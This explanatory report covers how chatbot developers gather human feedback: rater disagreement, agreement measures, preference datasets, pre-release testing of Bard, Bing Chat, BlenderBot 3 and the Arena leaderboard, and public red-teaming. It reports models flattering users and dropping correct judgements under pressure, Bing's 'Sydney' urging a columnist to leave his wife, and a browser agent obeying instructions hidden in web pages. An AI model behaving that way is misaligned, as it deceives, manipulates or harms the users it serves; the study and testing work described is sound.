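A model's critique can also mislead the rater, because models have biases too. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three then-leading models preferred flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. In the memory study, automatic judges favoured answers with personal details much more often than users did. The correlation between GPT-5.4's and the lawyers' rankings of the legal documents was only 0.375 when both used pairwise comparisons, and 0.200 when both used rubrics.

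Models can also be talked out of their judgements. Wu had language models choose between two answers and then pressed them to switch. A typical model switched 91.4% of the time. A rater who argues with such an assistant may therefore get it to withdraw a correct criticism.

These experiments tested models as judges, not as assistants to human raters, who can reject a bad critique. To find out whether critiques help, a developer can have raters judge the same answers with and without critiques, and count the errors they miss and the correct answers they wrongly reject in each case. The answers should come from a chatbot that has been through reinforcement learning. Before that training, Wen and colleagues' models made mistakes that people could often spot without help, so a test on such mistakes would make the critiques look more useful than they are.

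## When groups of raters disagree

Better tools for checking answers help raters catch errors they would otherwise miss, but they do little when two raters have read both answers carefully and still choose differently. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often different raters give the same judgement on the same item. It can be low for at least four reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. Asking more people usually fixes this, because the correct ratings will outnumber the mistaken one. Raters may also disagree because the guidelines are vague, so that one takes "helpful" to mean following the request to the letter and another, giving good advice. More votes won't settle that, but clearer wording might, as Nvidia's experience with HelpSteer2 suggests.

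Raters may also lack context. They can't judge whether a dose of medicine is safe without knowing whether it is for an adult or a child, so raters who guess differently will disagree. The developer can show them more of the conversation, or train the chatbot to ask for the missing details. Raters who have all the context may still disagree because they want different things. One grieving person may want a reply that mentions faith, while another would find it intrusive. Collecting more votes shows how many people prefer each reply, but doesn't determine which one the chatbot should give.

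### Which causes matter most

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of disagreement in two datasets whose prompts come mainly from real users. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. For HelpSteer2, the researchers put back the items Nvidia had left out because raters disagreed too much. Raters favoured opposite answers in about 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

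The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
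| Answering compared with refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not raters' errors. Much of this disagreement is about length and layout rather than moral values. However, they inferred the causes from the text, so when two responses differed in length, they couldn't tell a careless click from a disagreement about length. They also had no category for vague guidelines, although a sentence in the guidelines about the preferred length might have settled many of these cases.

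Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, instead had people judge the same material more than once. They took 720 prompts from Anthropic's data, each with two answers, and recruited 33 students from a graduate computer-science course. Two students judged each item, scoring each answer on its own from 1 to 5 and, at another time, comparing the two answers. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

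Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart. Only about a quarter of the items that were ambiguous in one format were also ambiguous in the other. They conclude that few items are hard for everyone, and that disagreement depends more on the task format and the judge than on the item.

Settled values probably did not cause most of the disagreement, because students agreed with themselves barely more often than with each other. A student gave the same verdict (A, B or neither) in both formats 60% of the time, while two different students comparing the same answers agreed 59% of the time. Some of the disagreement does seem to come from lasting differences between people, though. Individual students favoured opposite answers in the two formats in 12% of cases, compared with 14% to 19% between different students.

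The experiment tested items, formats and raters, so it can't rank the four causes described above. It does suggest that Zhang, Wang and colleagues may have counted some hesitation as a difference in taste. Dsouza and Kovatchev also tried small language models as raters. Most pairs of models agreed strongly, but the items they disagreed on were almost never the ones the students disagreed on, so a developer can't use agreement among such models as a sign that people would agree.

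### Correcting agreement for chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It can look impressive when one judgement is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check the same 100 answers, and each calls 90 safe and 10 unsafe. They both say "safe" for 84 answers and "unsafe" for 4, so their raw agreement is 88%.

If they had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, they would both have said "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa divides their gain over chance by the largest gain possible:

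κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

If each rater had called half of the answers unsafe, chance agreement would be 50% and the same raw figure would give a kappa of 0.76. The low kappa of 0.33 reflects disagreement about the cases that matter most here. Each rater flagged ten answers as unsafe, but only four of those were the same.

A weighted kappa treats a gap of one point on a scale as a smaller disagreement than a gap of four. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with the discarded items restored. Krippendorff's alpha is similar, but it compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle more than two raters and missing judgements. In their study of how raters read, de Langis and colleagues found an alpha of 0.25, which corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 62.5% when two choices are about equally common.

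None of these measures identifies the cause of disagreement. A low kappa could come from lazy raters or from careful raters with different values, so a developer that dismisses raters for disagreeing may be removing a point of view.

### One 60-40 split, two explanations

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 60 choose A. Those 60 may always prefer A while the other 40 always prefer B, or all 100 may be unsure, each choosing A 60% of the time. The expected split is 60-40 in both cases, so a single round can't distinguish them. Inter-rater agreement doesn't help either, because two raters picked at random would agree 51.5% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second.

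Asking the same people again helps tell the two groups apart. In the group with fixed preferences, all 100 people would repeat their choice. In the unsure group, each person would repeat it with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so about 48 would switch. After five rounds, everyone in the fixed group would have made the same choice every time (60 for A and 40 for B), compared with only about nine people in the unsure group.

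The developer should treat a group with fixed preferences differently from a group in which everyone is unsure. In the first group, a chatbot that always gives answer A disappoints the same 40 people every time. In the second, A is a slightly better default for everyone, so there is no minority to protect.

Real raters probably include both kinds, and they may remember their earlier choices. A developer can partly avoid the memory problem by using several prompts that raise the same issue. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pooling a person's responses can reveal. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their decisions, and a program then tried to identify who had given a response. It was right 57.3% of the time with one response and 96.4% with the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. The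 program relied partly on writing style, so the result shows that people have stable habits, but not necessarily stable values.

### Datasets that record who disagrees

Preference data with a single judgement per item can't support such checks. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected many judgements of the same conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. One part has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. The other has 350 conversations, each judged by the same 123 American raters. The researchers recruited these raters for a spread of ages and ethnic groups and later removed 19 of them for poor work.

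Large panels of raters matter because small ones often miss minority views. If a third of people consider a reply unsafe, a panel of three has about a 30% chance of including none of them.

Aroyo and colleagues also had safety experts label the 350 conversations. The majority of raters disagreed with the experts on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the expert saw a problem and the majority did not, and in 4% the reverse happened. The majority was not necessarily wrong, because the experts write the company's guidelines and may have applied rules that ordinary raters didn't know or understand. But a developer that relied on the majority alone would have passed 30% of the conversations against its own experts' advice. The researchers found that some demographic traits influenced safety judgements more than others, but they could not fully separate sincere differences from careless rating.

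PRISM (2024) is the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found people contradicting their own scores. It covers 1,500 people and answers from 21 models, and keeps each person's judgements separate. It includes American and British groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 473 people in total. However, 99% of its comparisons are in English, the median participant held only six conversations, and each prompt has only one rater. The dataset can show who prefers what, but not how different people judge the same pair of answers.

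In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found another limitation that affects PRISM and most other preference data. The Meta team and the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. For most prompts, two answers reflected opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, or economic security and self-expression. A third was balanced, and the fourth came unedited from a Llama model.

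People within every country differed widely in what they chose, but the 21 chatbots that the researchers tested gave similar answers. The chatbots' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side and matched only 41% of people's scores. Chance probably explains part of the spread among people, though it doesn't explain the chatbots' similarity. Each person's score on a dimension rests on about seven choices, and someone picking at random among the three edited answers would land at least 0.14 from the midpoint of the 0-to-1 scale about half of the time.

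This similarity limits which preferences raters can express. When the researchers generated four answers independently, as developers usually do, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and one stressing security 30% of the time. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

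They then tested whether a model could learn each set of values from the resulting data. With independently generated answers, fine-tuned models were barely closer to the chosen values than the originals, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied answers from a single model, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70–90% of the time. Adding more models is therefore a poor substitute for asking for different answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the data, not whether people would like the outcome. It also doesn't establish how much variety is needed.

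The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how people disagree about the same prompt. The median participant made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which also lets researchers study one person's preferences across many prompts.

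### Public judgements and OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's Model Spec, a long public document that sets out how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer may depend on one's values. Three of the answers represented different realistic opinions, which should have reduced the problem of similar candidates. Participants also explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria.

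GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the raters did not read themselves. The raters agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, guessing would give 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had earlier training on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

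A reasoning model turned these gaps into proposals by searching for rule changes that would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes by hand. The researcher noticed, for example, that people wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some for the next version of the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest. One adopted change clarified the rule on political content for broad audiences, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a weak source because it is a vendor's summary.

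OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. The study also required participants to read English, and it asked them about single answers rather than wider effects such as large-scale political manipulation. It influenced the wording of OpenAI's rules, but the company decided which objections counted. A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), paired contested prompts with explicit rubrics drawn from the crowd, so outsiders can inspect why people preferred an answer as well as which one they chose.

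### Majority vote and its alternatives

Majority vote takes little effort and works well against random mistakes. Its main weakness is that it turns a lasting split among raters into a single correct answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 scores. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two answers when raters agreed, and 1.34 when they strongly favoured opposite answers. The chatbot then gets nearly as much reward for pleasing one side of a dispute as for giving an answer everyone prefers.

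Keeping every vote did not solve this for ordinary reward models, but models that predict a range of scores for each answer were better at recognising disputed pairs. Given one disputed and one undisputed pair, the best of these models identified the disputed one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That might be accurate enough to decide which pairs need more raters, but not to decide automatically whose preferences to follow.

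A developer could instead train separate models for different countries or groups. This would help where a group shares a preference, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues found wide differences within every country in their survey. A model for Italians would still disappoint many Italians, and it might infer a user's religion or politics from their nationality. The developer would also need enough data from each group.

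Letting users choose avoids such guesses. A person can ask for shorter answers or a religious perspective without imposing either on anyone else, so choice is a natural remedy for the disputes about length and layout that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found so often. But some choices affect other people, so the developer has to set limits. The judgments of OpenAI's participants differed most from its rules on political and sexual content, where people often dispute the limits themselves. Someone also has to choose the default for users who never open the settings.

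Written rules make such decisions visible and help a developer act consistently, for instance by having the chatbot ask a question when a request is unclear. A chatbot that does this may score lower in automated tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined 50 of the most divisive prompts in a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. In six unclear cases a chatbot asked for clarification, and its response lost in five of them.

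A harder problem is deciding who should write the rules. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, point out that it is unclear how to choose a model's principles fairly. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people about the values behind their views instead of counting votes for answers. They combined the values of 500 Americans on divisive prompts into a shared map, and 89% of participants considered the result fair. That is encouraging, but the participants all came from one country, and the researchers did not then train a model. People may accept a set of values more readily than the answers of a chatbot trained on it.

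## Testing with a community before release

People can approve of a chatbot's rules and still dislike talking to it, so developers eventually have to let them try it. Community testers ask their own questions and come back the next day, so they can find faults that nobody thought to include in a rating queue.

### Who gets in and what they see

| Programme | Who gets in | What they use | How they report |
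|---|---|---|---|
| Staff trial | Employees, sometimes thousands | Early and often unstable versions | Internal chat, bug reports |
| Invited trusted testers | Customers, academics or others the developer picks | A nearly finished version, often in confidence | Forms, shared documents, calls |
| Opt-in early version | Any user who switches it on | A new model or feature inside the ordinary product | Buttons, forums |
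| Limited public preview | People from a waiting list, a country or a payment plan | The whole product, with warnings | Buttons, and often social media |
| Tester group in an institution | Some of a customer's staff or students | Features not yet open to everyone there | The institution's own support desk |
| Public voting site | Anyone | Two answers from unnamed models | A vote |

The large developers run several of these kinds of test at once. OpenAI runs staff trials and gives safety researchers early access, and after its sycophantic GPT-4o update it also promised an opt-in alpha phase. Google also recruits power users, and in May 2025 it announced that trusted testers would get Deep Think, a slower reasoning mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, before subscribers.

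In August 2025 Anthropic opened a pilot of Claude as a browser extension to 1,000 subscribers. In the company's own tests, instructions hidden in web pages and emails had caused the program to take harmful actions in 23.6% of attempts without new defences and 11.2% with them. A developer that already knows of such a common fault needs testers to show which sites and tasks people use the program for, rather than to discover the fault. It also has a good reason to keep the group small.

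Customers can run tester groups too. At California State University, Chico, some users of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, get new features before the rest of the campus. According to Chico State's *ChatGPT Edu Feature Tester*, people apply through a support ticket, and the IT division admits them when it needs more testers. It wants a small group that covers many disciplines and roles. Testers try the feature in realistic campus situations and may read draft instructions. The division mainly wants to know what questions other users will ask and whether the documentation is clear, so the program tests the campus's readiness more than the model.

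### Designing a programme

Which testers a developer needs depends on what it wants to learn. Specialists are useful for finding errors in their field, but only a roughly random sample of users can show how often ordinary people get a bad answer. Google asks applicants about their backgrounds, which can help it fill gaps in the group, but it still misses people who would never apply.

Confidentiality terms let a developer show testers unfinished work without the press reporting on it. They also stop testers from asking other people whether they have seen the same fault, and from warning anyone if the developer ignores a serious report. A private forum lets testers compare faults, but they should file their own first impressions before reading anyone else's. To let testers warn others, the terms need a clause on when they may speak publicly.

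Testers can use the chatbot freely or work through set tasks. Free use shows what people want from it, including things the developer never planned for. Set tasks make sure somebody tries the less popular features, and allow a fair comparison between two versions because both are tested with the same requests. Developers can start with free use and turn the faults testers find into tasks for the next version.

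A good reporting form links each report to the exact message and saves the earlier conversation, the model version and any settings. Without these details, staff may be unable to reproduce the fault, which is already difficult because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a fault appears in one attempt out of five, someone who retries the prompt five times has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of never seeing it, so failing to reproduce a fault is a weak reason to close a report.

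Feedback forms miss testers who stop using the chatbot without reporting a problem. An interview can reveal, for example, that someone stopped using it for work after it invented a figure. Interviews take a lot of staff time, so they suit a small part of the pool, preferably including people who have reported nothing. It also makes sense to have the person who reported a fault try the fix, since they know what they were trying to do.

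Staff should also tell testers whether they fixed a reported fault, already knew about it, or consider the behaviour correct. People who never get an answer will probably report less. Chico State's instructions explain how testers can send optional comments, but not how the university will respond.

### Google's AI Test Kitchen and Bard

Google was cautious with AI Test Kitchen, a 2022 app for trying LaMDA, the conversational model it later used for Bard. Thousands of Google employees tested the model first, and the company then planned to invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers, according to Quartz's *Google's AI Test Kitchen chatbot will be invitation only*. That August, Google opened a waiting list to the public. By October the app had reached New Zealand, where Google (2022) promised a gradual rollout and changing demonstrations. The first three demonstrations were narrow: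 one described an imagined place, one broke a goal into steps, and one was supposed to talk only about dogs.

Testers could rate each of LaMDA's replies as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. In *Join us in AI Test Kitchen*, Warkentin (2022) promised that Google would not link this data to their accounts. A reply can be both nice and untrue, so labels like these work best if people can pick more than one. Keeping ratings separate from accounts protects testers' privacy, but makes it harder to ask them what they meant or to notice if one person filed most of the complaints.

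ZDNET's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing* reports that Google's specialists had found subtle but harmful replies even after earlier rounds of testing. The narrow demonstrations limited the damage such replies could do, but they also limited what the public could find, because someone chatting about dogs is unlikely to discover how the model handles questions about astronomy or medicine.

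Google moved much faster after ChatGPT appeared. In an internal memo seen by CNBC, it told the LaMDA team to prioritize a response. It was testing products including a chatbot called Apprentice Bard. On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard and opened it to trusted testers. In Google's own promotional example, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Google responded that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with the trusted testers.

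The trusted testers had barely begun, so the mistake is weak evidence of how well they worked. It shows that staff could miss a false statement in a single answer they had chosen to publish. Google opened a public waiting list for Bard in the United States and Britain on 21 March, about six weeks after the announcement. It doesn't appear to have published what the trusted testers found during that time, so outsiders can't judge how much the testers contributed.

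### Microsoft's Bing Chat preview

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a search assistant based on an OpenAI model, and admitted people from a waiting list. Within days, testers were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted them or insisted that the year was still 2022. In the best-known case, the chatbot called itself Sydney during a conversation of about two hours with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

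After the first week, Microsoft reported on its blog that it had testers in 169 countries and that 71% of them had given the AI answers a thumbs up. It also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its intended tone. On 17 February it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is a question and a reply. It raised the limits slightly a few days later.

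The preview was partly a success because it exposed a serious fault within about a week. Microsoft had tested the chatbot beforehand, but evidently not enough in the long, personal conversations that some people wanted to have with it. The average rating would not have revealed the problem, because most people asked ordinary search questions and got acceptable answers. The five-turn limit protected users, but while it lasted, Microsoft could not use the preview to test whether an improved version would behave better in a long conversation.

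An earlier warning came in November 2022, when a user on one of Microsoft's support forums complained about a rude chatbot called "Sidney". Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested a chatbot named Sydney in India. It isn't clear whether anyone on the Bing team read the complaint. A public forum is useful for testing only if someone is assigned to read it and pass on what they find.

### BlenderBot 3 and feedback given in bad faith

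Meta published much more about its own experiment. In August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could click thumbs up or thumbs down next to any reply (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, or something else. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Users could also untick a box to keep a conversation out of Meta's research data.

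A safety filter checked both the user's and the chatbot's messages and changed the subject if it found something unsafe. The chatbot still began making racist statements after its launch, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient*.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks. They called a conversation adversarial if the safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of about a quarter. In these conversations, 2.4% of the chatbot's replies were inappropriate, compared with 0.6% in the others. Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge samples of replies, three people to each, to see how far users' reactions could be trusted:

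| Users' reaction | Number of replies | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Other complaint | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

Complaints were informative, though crowdworkers still considered about half of the replies that drew one to be good. A thumbs up was much less informative, since people had no objection to most replies anyway. The table also suggests that users left most bad replies unreported. If the samples were typical, BlenderBot 3 gave roughly 495,000 bad replies in this period, and users complained about some 29,000 of them, or 6%. A developer that relied on the number of complaints would have greatly underestimated the problem.

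Some users also gave bad feedback on purpose. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, a companion paper from 2022, Meta's researchers simulated several kinds of troll. Some reversed every label, some only marked unsafe messages as safe, and lazy ones answered at random. A safety classifier trained on the contributors' labels was wrong 4% of the time when all of them were honest and 31% of the time when half of them reversed the labels.

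The researchers' best defence considered all of each person's feedback. They trained a classifier on part of the data, had it predict the labels in the rest, and noted where people disagreed with it. Repeated disagreement is more suspicious than a single case, which might be a slip or a classifier error, so the method removed all feedback from people who disagreed repeatedly, as well as individual labels that looked wrong. This reduced the error rate from 31% to 12%. Removing exactly the trolls, which is possible only in a simulation, reduced it to 8%. When there were no trolls, the filter raised the error rate slightly, from 4% to 5%.

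Filtering out suspicious users helped less on the real website. Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict whether crowdworkers would call a reply good, and filtering raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on crowdworkers' own judgements gave 88.8% with about a quarter as many labels, though the test favoured those labels because it measured agreement with other crowdworkers. Filtering may also remove honest people with unusual views, so a developer should read some of the feedback before discarding it.

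Public use revealed dangers that earlier tests had missed. Meta's safety filter scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on older collections of messages, but only 51 on messages from the website. The score combines how many unsafe messages a filter catches with how many of the messages it flags are actually unsafe. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the filter had been running on the site, so the remaining unsafe messages were ones it had already missed. Meta needed those messages to improve the filter, and a version retrained with them scored 98 on the website data. In a final comparison, crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the updated chatbot's replies good, up from 85.3%.

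### Public votes on unnamed models

Researchers launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. Anyone can type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It became independent of the research group LMSYS in September 2024, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). It was known as LMArena until January 2026 and is now called Arena. Arena says it has more than 5 million monthly users.

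Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how developers can test an unreleased model on its site under a codename. The model stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes and a stable score, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the result privately and removes the model. It also shares conversation data, so the developer can see what people asked as well as how they voted. Voters don't know whose model they are judging, so a famous name doesn't affect their votes. But voters don't give reasons, and someone who sees a dangerous answer may just vote for the other one and move on.

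The procedure also lets a developer test many versions and publish only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data from 2 million of these votes and 243 models. They identified 27 unreleased versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They argue that if a developer publishes only its best result, some of its lead would be luck.

To demonstrate this, they entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. LMArena objected, correctly, that this gap was within the normal margin of error. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, and a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of votes. But a developer could exploit that margin of error by entering many copies and keeping the highest score.

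The two sides disagree about how large the advantage is. The paper gives it as about 100 points from testing 10 versions in a summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in a later passage. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena dismisses the larger figure because it rests on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. By LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 versions gains about 11 points with 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. If 3,000 is the number of votes per version, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, the gain at Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes would be about 11 × √3, or 19 points, which is far below 100 but enough to move a model past several close rivals.

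New votes remove luck but not a real difference between versions. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models scored between them. LMArena considers it a good thing if testing helps developers find their best model, and it is if the voters want the same things as the people who will use the product. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may become fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

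There is some evidence for that concern. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena points out that this test has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

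Singh and colleagues also complain that the companies with the most popular models get most of the data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. LMArena countered that open models account for 40.9% of the site's activity, not 8.8%. Much of this dispute is about definitions, since the paper's 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding those whose developers publish just the model itself brings the paper's estimate to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

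Neither side is neutral. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. LMArena depends on developers' cooperation and has sold them evaluation services since September 2025. Still, LMArena's reply to the central complaint is weak. It stressed that it publishes the score only for the model a company releases. Willison answered that this does not address the main point, because companies can still test dozens of models and keep the disappointing scores private.

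A separate incident showed why the released model has to be the one people voted on. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena without making it clear enough that it had customised the model to please human judges. LMArena criticised Meta, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and promised to change its rules, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

Some of the rules did change. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost vanished from voting, although only 47 were officially retired. After that count, in June 2025, the site began keeping a public list of the models it has retired. If a company promotes an unreleased model's score, it must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If a model was tested anonymously before its launch, LMArena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. LMArena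 first proposed this only for companies testing more than 10 versions at once, and would have required 2,000 votes. The current rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

Arena did not adopt the two strictest proposals, which were to publish every test score and to cap the number of versions each company could test at a time, for example at three. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still allows multiple versions "subject to our system's constraints" and keeps their results private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a new model near the top was the company's only attempt or the best of thirty.

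### What a pool of testers can detect

Suppose 200 testers each have 10 conversations with a new chatbot, and a certain fault occurs in one conversation out of 1,000. The chance that a single conversation avoids the fault is 0.999, so the chance that all 2,000 avoid it is:

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.135

If a developer tests a chatbot in 2,000 conversations, there is a 13.5% chance of never seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000, the chance is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. Yet a chatbot with a million conversations a day would produce that second fault about 100 times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a developer needs roughly three divided by its frequency, or 3,000 conversations for the first fault and 30,000 for the second.

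This calculation assumes that the conversations are independent and that testers use the chatbot as ordinary users will. Real faults often affect only some users. Suppose the one-in-1,000 fault affects only one user in 200, perhaps those who write in a particular dialect, and occurs in one in five of their conversations. The overall frequency is the same, but the chance of missing the fault rises from 13.5% to about 41%, mainly because the pool may not include anyone who writes that way. Testing with 2,000 people who have one conversation each is more likely to find such a fault than testing with 200 people who have ten each.

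Testers also have to report the faults they find. If they report half of them, the developer has a 37% chance of never hearing about the one-in-1,000 fault. If they report only 6%, as BlenderBot 3's users seem to have done with bad replies, the chance is 89%. Invited testers who have agreed to write reports should report a larger share of faults than casual website visitors, but making it easier for existing testers to report may still help more than recruiting new ones.

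One report may not be enough either, because staff can easily dismiss a single odd conversation. With 2,000 independent conversations, there is a 41% chance that the one-in-1,000 fault appears at most once. A developer should treat a lack of reports as evidence against common faults, but as almost no evidence about rare ones. If a rare fault could be disastrous, the developer needs people to search for it deliberately.

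### Volunteers and slow harms

People who volunteer to test a chatbot probably enjoy new technology and know how to write a good prompt. They may forgive mistakes that would make other people give up, and may try to break the chatbot in ways that few others would. Recruiting more volunteers like them doesn't make the feedback more representative of other users.

Even on a single website, Arena, people who are in the middle of a task ask different questions from people who have come to compare models. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, these comparisons had longer and harder prompts than its usual votes, and more requests for code. Users also tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena now corrects its scores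 for both tendencies.

Such differences can hide a fault. If a chatbot says something cruel in one out of 100 conversations about bereavement, and such conversations make up 1% of ordinary use, the fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations overall. If volunteers raise the subject only a tenth as often as ordinary users, 2,000 test conversations have a 98% chance of missing the fault, compared with 82% if they raised it as often as ordinary users. A developer can compare the subjects of test conversations with those of its existing product, then recruit people or set tasks to fill the gaps. This works only for subjects the developer thinks to compare, and a new kind of product has no existing users to compare with.

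Some harms develop slowly over many conversations. A person might come to depend on a chatbot for company, or become more convinced of a false belief because the chatbot keeps agreeing with them. Each answer may look harmless on its own. If the harm takes six weeks to develop, a two-week preview will miss it, no matter how many testers take part.

To find such harms, a developer could follow a smaller group for several months and interview its members at intervals. It would also need a similar group using the old version or no chatbot, because people's moods and friendships change for other reasons. The results can also mislead if people who dislike the chatbot drop out, because the remaining group will look more satisfied every month, and perhaps more attached.

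Few developers keep a model unchanged long enough for a study lasting several months. Arena's changelog lists Claude Opus 5 on 27 July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 23 September, about eight weeks later. A three-month study of the first model would have finished after its successor was in use. A developer can move the same group to each new version, but it will then be hard to tell which model caused a change that took months to appear.

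## Public exercises that look for harmful answers

In an organised red-teaming exercise, people deliberately look for one kind of fault, whereas community testers mostly come across faults while trying to do something else. The organisers define the harm, give participants a task, record every conversation and set a rule for deciding whether the model failed. Without the record and the rule, a screenshot of a shocking answer is only an anecdote, because nobody can see what came before it or how many attempts it took.

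### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early data on harmful answers. In 38,961 conversations, 324 American crowdworkers tried to get a chatbot to say something harmful. They wrote down a plan before each attempt, picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn, and rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end.

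Participants reported success in about 35% of attempts. That figure combines attempts against twelve models (four kinds in three sizes), and nearly half of the attempts (17,739) were against one model. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts. Anthropic paid most crowdworkers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused one template with a few words changed.

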